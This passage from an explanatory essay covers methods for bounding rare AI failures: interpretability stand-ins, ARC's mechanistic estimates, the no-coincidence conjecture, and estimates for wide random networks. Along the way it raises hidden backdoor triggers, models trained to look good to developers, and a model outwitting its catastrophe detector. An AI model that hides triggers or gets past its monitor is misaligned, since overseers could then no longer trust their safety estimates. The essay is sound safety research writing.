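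Another approach is to prove less about a larger model. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) studies the simpler networks, including sparse autoencoders, that researchers use as readable stand-ins for parts of a language model. In one example, the most active features for a request about cultivating a pathogen concerned pathogens. After a slight rewording, the most active features concerned workplace culture, so an inspector relying on them would have let the request through.

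Ladner and Althoff prove a limit on how far a stand-in can differ from the part of the model it replaces when words in a given sentence are swapped for synonyms. Like Hadad and colleagues' certified circuits, these proofs cover every point in a region. For one layer of GPT-2, retraining the stand-in reduced the proven limit by about 90%. Even then, Ladner and Althoff could guarantee a place in the top 20 for only two or three of the 20 most active features. The stand-in may not be the only source of the instability, because changing a single word to a synonym changed the model's own prediction of the next word in 21% of cases.

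These results apply to sentences close to one that someone has already chosen. They also treat each layer separately because current verifiers cannot track every possible change through an entire language model.

### Replacing the worst case with a typical one

Gross and colleagues suggest that researchers could sometimes assume typical errors instead of the worst ones. For example, if 100 independent errors each add or subtract 1, their total can reach 100, but it will usually be around 10. An estimate based on the typical total may therefore be useful where a proof is vacuous, but it will sometimes be wrong.

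ARC, the non-profit that devised the 100-bit example, wants to use such estimates to calculate how often a model would cause a catastrophe. It also funded Gross and colleagues' work. ARC calls an estimate "mechanistic" if it follows from the structure of the computation and does not rely on the model behaving on untested inputs as it did on tested ones. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* applies the same rule to a model's parts. If two neurons are correlated on 100 sampled inputs, the estimate must not rely on their being correlated on the rest. ARC says that it has no precise definition of "mechanistic".

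One of its examples comes from number theory. Suppose we want to know what share of the whole numbers below 2^30 have an even number of prime factors. We might start with an estimate of one half and treat the numbers as independent, so that checking one doesn't change our estimate for any other. If we then check 1,000 numbers and find that 600 have an even number of prime factors, we adjust the estimate only for those 1,000, whereas a pollster would put the overall share near 60%.

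ARC does not prove the independence assumption, but notes that it would follow from the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. More generally, ARC thinks that if such an assumption fails, it fails for a reason that somebody could add to the estimate.

ARC doesn't expect people to understand the explanations behind its estimates. An explanation could be as long as the network's list of weights and just as unreadable, provided an algorithm can use it.

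### Three conditions that rarely hold

ARC illustrates the possible savings with a detector that reports a catastrophe only if three conditions all hold. In the assistant, the conditions might be that the internal detector misses a request for the key, that the steering component fails to produce a refusal, and that the output filter misses the key in the reply. Suppose each happens on one message in a million. If researchers know from the system's structure that the three are independent, they can multiply:

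10^−6 × 10^−6 × 10^−6 = 10^−18.

Measuring a rate this low directly would take about 10^18 messages. Measuring the three conditions separately would take about 3 million, a million for each. Those measurements would be rough, since a million messages contain on average only one that meets a given condition. Measuring each rate to within about 10% would take about 100 million messages per condition, which is still far fewer than 10^18.

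The saving depends entirely on the three failures being independent. If the same messages cause all three, the true probability of a leak is 10^−6, a trillion times the estimate. A much smaller overlap would also make the estimate far too low, for example if one in a thousand of the messages that get past the detector also defeated the other two protections, perhaps by asking for the key in code.

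| How the failures are related | Probability of a leak | Leaks at ten million messages a day |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 10^−18 | One in about 270 million years |
| One in a thousand shared | 10^−9 | One in 100 days |
| All shared | 10^−6 | Ten a day |

The 3 million test messages would have only about a 0.3% chance of including one that defeats all three protections in the middle row. Tests therefore can't establish that the protections are independent, just as they couldn't show that test results and evidence of mechanism have separate errors. Researchers would have to show from the system's structure that nothing in a message can affect more than one protection. That seems unlikely to be true of the assistant, because its detector and steering component belong to the same network and respond to the same words.

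### The matching sampling principle

ARC believes that a mechanistic estimate should always be able to do at least as well as random sampling. It calls this the matching sampling principle. The statement uses these symbols:

- M is a network's architecture and θ its parameters.
- c is a context and x is a random input, so the network's output is M_θ(c, x).
- π is an explanation of the network's structure.
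- ε is a tolerance, which is smaller when we want a more accurate estimate.
- G is the estimate of the average output over x in context c.

According to the principle, every architecture has an estimator, and every setting of the parameters has an explanation of about the same length as the parameters or shorter, such that three things are true for any ε. The estimator takes no longer than about 1/ε² runs of the network. It is mechanistic. And its squared error, averaged over contexts, satisfies

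E_c[(G − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² × E_c[Var_x(M_θ(c, x))],

where E means an average over the variable named beside it, and Var means the variance.

For example, if ε is 0.01, the estimator may take as long as 10,000 runs of the network. If the network outputs 0 and 1 equally often, the variance is 0.25 and the squared error may be at most 0.000025, a typical error of 0.005. Averaging the network's outputs on 10,000 random inputs would give the same typical error.

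If the estimator had to find only one average, the explanation could simply contain the answer. The context prevents this, because the explanation is too short to contain the answers for a vast number of contexts. It therefore has to describe something about how the network works.

ARC aims only to match sampling because some networks contain nothing to explain. If a network's average depends on 1,024 effectively random results and there is time to calculate only 512, neither sampling nor a mechanistic estimate can do much better than the other. ARC hopes that an estimator that always does at least as well as sampling would do much better on trained networks, which have far more structure. *Low probability estimation*, a talk about this research, suggests that the principle of matching sampling could also give mechanistic interpretability a formal definition tied to its practical value.

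Under the principle, a suitable explanation exists, but a developer would also have to find it. ARC therefore has a second version, in which an algorithm builds the explanation while the network trains, taking about as long as the training itself. This would roughly double the computation needed, but ARC considers the extra computation well worth using to avoid a catastrophe.

### Must there be an explanation?

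ARC's confidence that explanations exist comes from the mathematician Timothy Gowers's idea that any apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics has a reason. For example, if 11% of the digits of pi turned out to be 3s, instead of 10%, mathematicians would expect to find a reason. ARC's paper *A computational no-coincidence principle* proposes a precise version of this idea for circuits.

The proposal concerns reversible circuits with 3n input bits and 3n output bits, in which every output comes from exactly one input. The coincidence is that no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros, which is a universal claim about the circuit. With n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros, and a random output does so one time in 1,024. We would therefore expect about 1,000 exceptions to the claim, and the probability of finding none by chance is about e^−1024, or 10^−445.

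The no-coincidence conjecture is that there is a fast checking program that accepts every circuit where the universal claim is true, when given a suitable and reasonably short explanation, and rejects 99% of random circuits whatever explanation it is given.

If the figure were 100% instead of 99%, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which means roughly that every true universal claim about a circuit has a short proof. Most computer scientists doubt this. ARC's weaker version requires only a short explanation of why the claim is not an outrageous coincidence.

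Such an explanation may leave the claim more likely false than true. Suppose a circuit copies its first n bits unchanged and scrambles the other 2n with no visible pattern. There are 2^n ways to fill in the scrambled bits that are not fixed at zero. We would expect one exception among them on average, and the chance of none is about 1/e, or 37%. ARC says the checking program should accept this circuit, because having no exceptions would no longer be surprising. But about 63% of such circuits have an exception. The conjecture could therefore be true without giving the owner of the key much reason to believe that a particular system never fails.

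ARC thinks that, if the conjecture is true, standard mathematics probably cannot prove it. In *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) propose certain wide networks with random weights as another place to test the idea, because their outputs are nearly independent. The post *amplifying the computational no coincidence conjecture* shows that, with an extra assumption, the conjecture implies much stronger versions of itself.

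### Progress on random networks

In May 2026 ARC published its clearest success so far. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimated the average output of networks with random weights without running any inputs through them. An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a simple network in which each layer multiplies its input by a table of weights and then applies a fixed function to each result.

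The inputs follow a known bell curve, from which Wu and colleagues calculate an approximate distribution for the activity in the first layer. They keep track of its cumulants, which describe the averages, how pairs of neurons vary together, and sometimes how larger groups do. They repeat the calculation for each later layer and read off the average at the output.

They proved that for networks of fixed depth with certain activation functions, the method can reach a given accuracy faster than sampling by a factor equal to the network's width, provided the network is wide enough. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it sometimes needed less than a hundredth as many operations as sampling. It did even better on rare events. With a computing budget equivalent to N samples, it sometimes estimated probabilities a hundred times smaller than 1/N to within 30%. If N is a million, that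 is a probability of 10^−8, and sampling would almost certainly miss an event that rare.

This result is the most promising for safety, because developers most need an estimate when tests show no failures. ARC suggests in *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* that developers could also train a model to reduce its estimated rate of dangerous behaviour, even if that behaviour never occurred in training.

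However, the result covers an average over random networks, and the estimates get worse with depth. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error, relative to the variance, is at most proportional to (L/n)^K, where L is the number of hidden layers, n the width and K the size of the largest groups of neurons they track. At width 256 with K = 2, going from four layers to 32 would raise this limit 64-fold. ARC launched a public contest in June 2026 to find better methods. In *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, it wrote that its own methods "break down as the depth grows". Entrants who tried the published method on 32-layer networks found that it did worse than sampling.

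### Problems with trained models

Trained networks are harder still, because training can make a particular relationship among many neurons important, and a method that tracks only small groups of neurons would miss it. With random weights, activity in a wide network stays close to a bell curve, so a few cumulants describe it well. A hidden condition, such as the year being 2024, might depend on a relationship that the method misses. ARC compares its plan to a proof by induction, in which random networks are the first case and researchers would update the explanation after each step of training. It has not yet found a way to do the updating. In late 2025 it reported progress on two-layer networks in which only the second layer was trained, but it says even tiny trained networks remain challenging.

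ARC acknowledges other obstacles in its 2026 overview. It says it does not fully understand a single non-trivial example of how to identify structure and use it in an estimate. It also discusses obfuscation, which means rewriting a program so that no efficient observer can learn anything from the code beyond what the program does with its inputs. Most cryptographers believe this is possible. If a network's weights were scrambled this way, reading them would be no better than testing the network. ARC hopes to avoid the problem by recording structure as it forms during training, which someone who receives only the finished model could not do.

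Real inputs cause a further difficulty. The inputs to the random networks follow a known bell curve, but developers can't calculate from a model's weights how often people will ask it for help with homework. ARC accepts that developers must learn this from samples, and argues that doing so is safe because training may have shaped the model to look good to its developers, whereas nothing has shaped the world to do so. This argument is reasonable for ordinary users but less so for thieves, who choose their messages according to what the model does.

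### What each result would say about every case

Most of the differences between compact proofs and mechanistic estimates come from the opposite ways they treat the unexplained parts of a network.

| | Compact proof | Mechanistic estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption about unexplained parts | They do as much damage as possible | They behave as typical parts would |
| Result | A guaranteed minimum | A best estimate |
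| Effect of a wrong explanation | A weaker guarantee | Possibly a false estimate |
| Main success so far | Small trained networks | Wide networks with random weights |

The third row matters most if someone has a reason to mislead. A compact proof remains valid even if the explanation comes from an untrusted source. ARC expects the algorithm that watches training to be accurate on average, so it does not require its estimator to check the explanation. A developer would therefore have to trust that algorithm.

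An estimate of the failure probability can support a universal claim only if it is much smaller than 1/N, where N is the number of inputs. If the inputs are equally likely and the estimate is p, the expected number of inputs that fail is N × p. If the estimate is sound, the probability that at least one input fails is no higher than this. For the four-number task, an estimate of 10^−9 would give an expected 0.017 failures, and so at least a 98% probability that there are none.

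The same reasoning does little to support the universal claim about the assistant. Its domain D contains at least 10^5000 messages, so even a failure probability of 10^−18 would leave about 10^4982 messages that reveal the key. To be 99% confident that there are none, the owner would need an estimate below 10^−5002. Most of those messages are gibberish that nobody will ever send, so an estimate of 10^−18 would still be very reassuring about ordinary use, but it would support only the statistical claim about the key.

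A single proof can cover 10^5000 messages as easily as ten, but it needs an exact statement of what the system must never do. "Never print this string of characters" is easy to state, but like the output filter, it covers less than the key's owner wants. Nobody has an exact statement of a harm such as helping someone build a weapon.

ARC would use another AI system to detect catastrophic outputs, and estimate how often the model triggers this detector. ARC acknowledges that a model cleverer than the detector could find catastrophic outputs that the detector classifies as safe. The estimate would then leave out those outputs, even if it were correct about how often the model triggers the detector.
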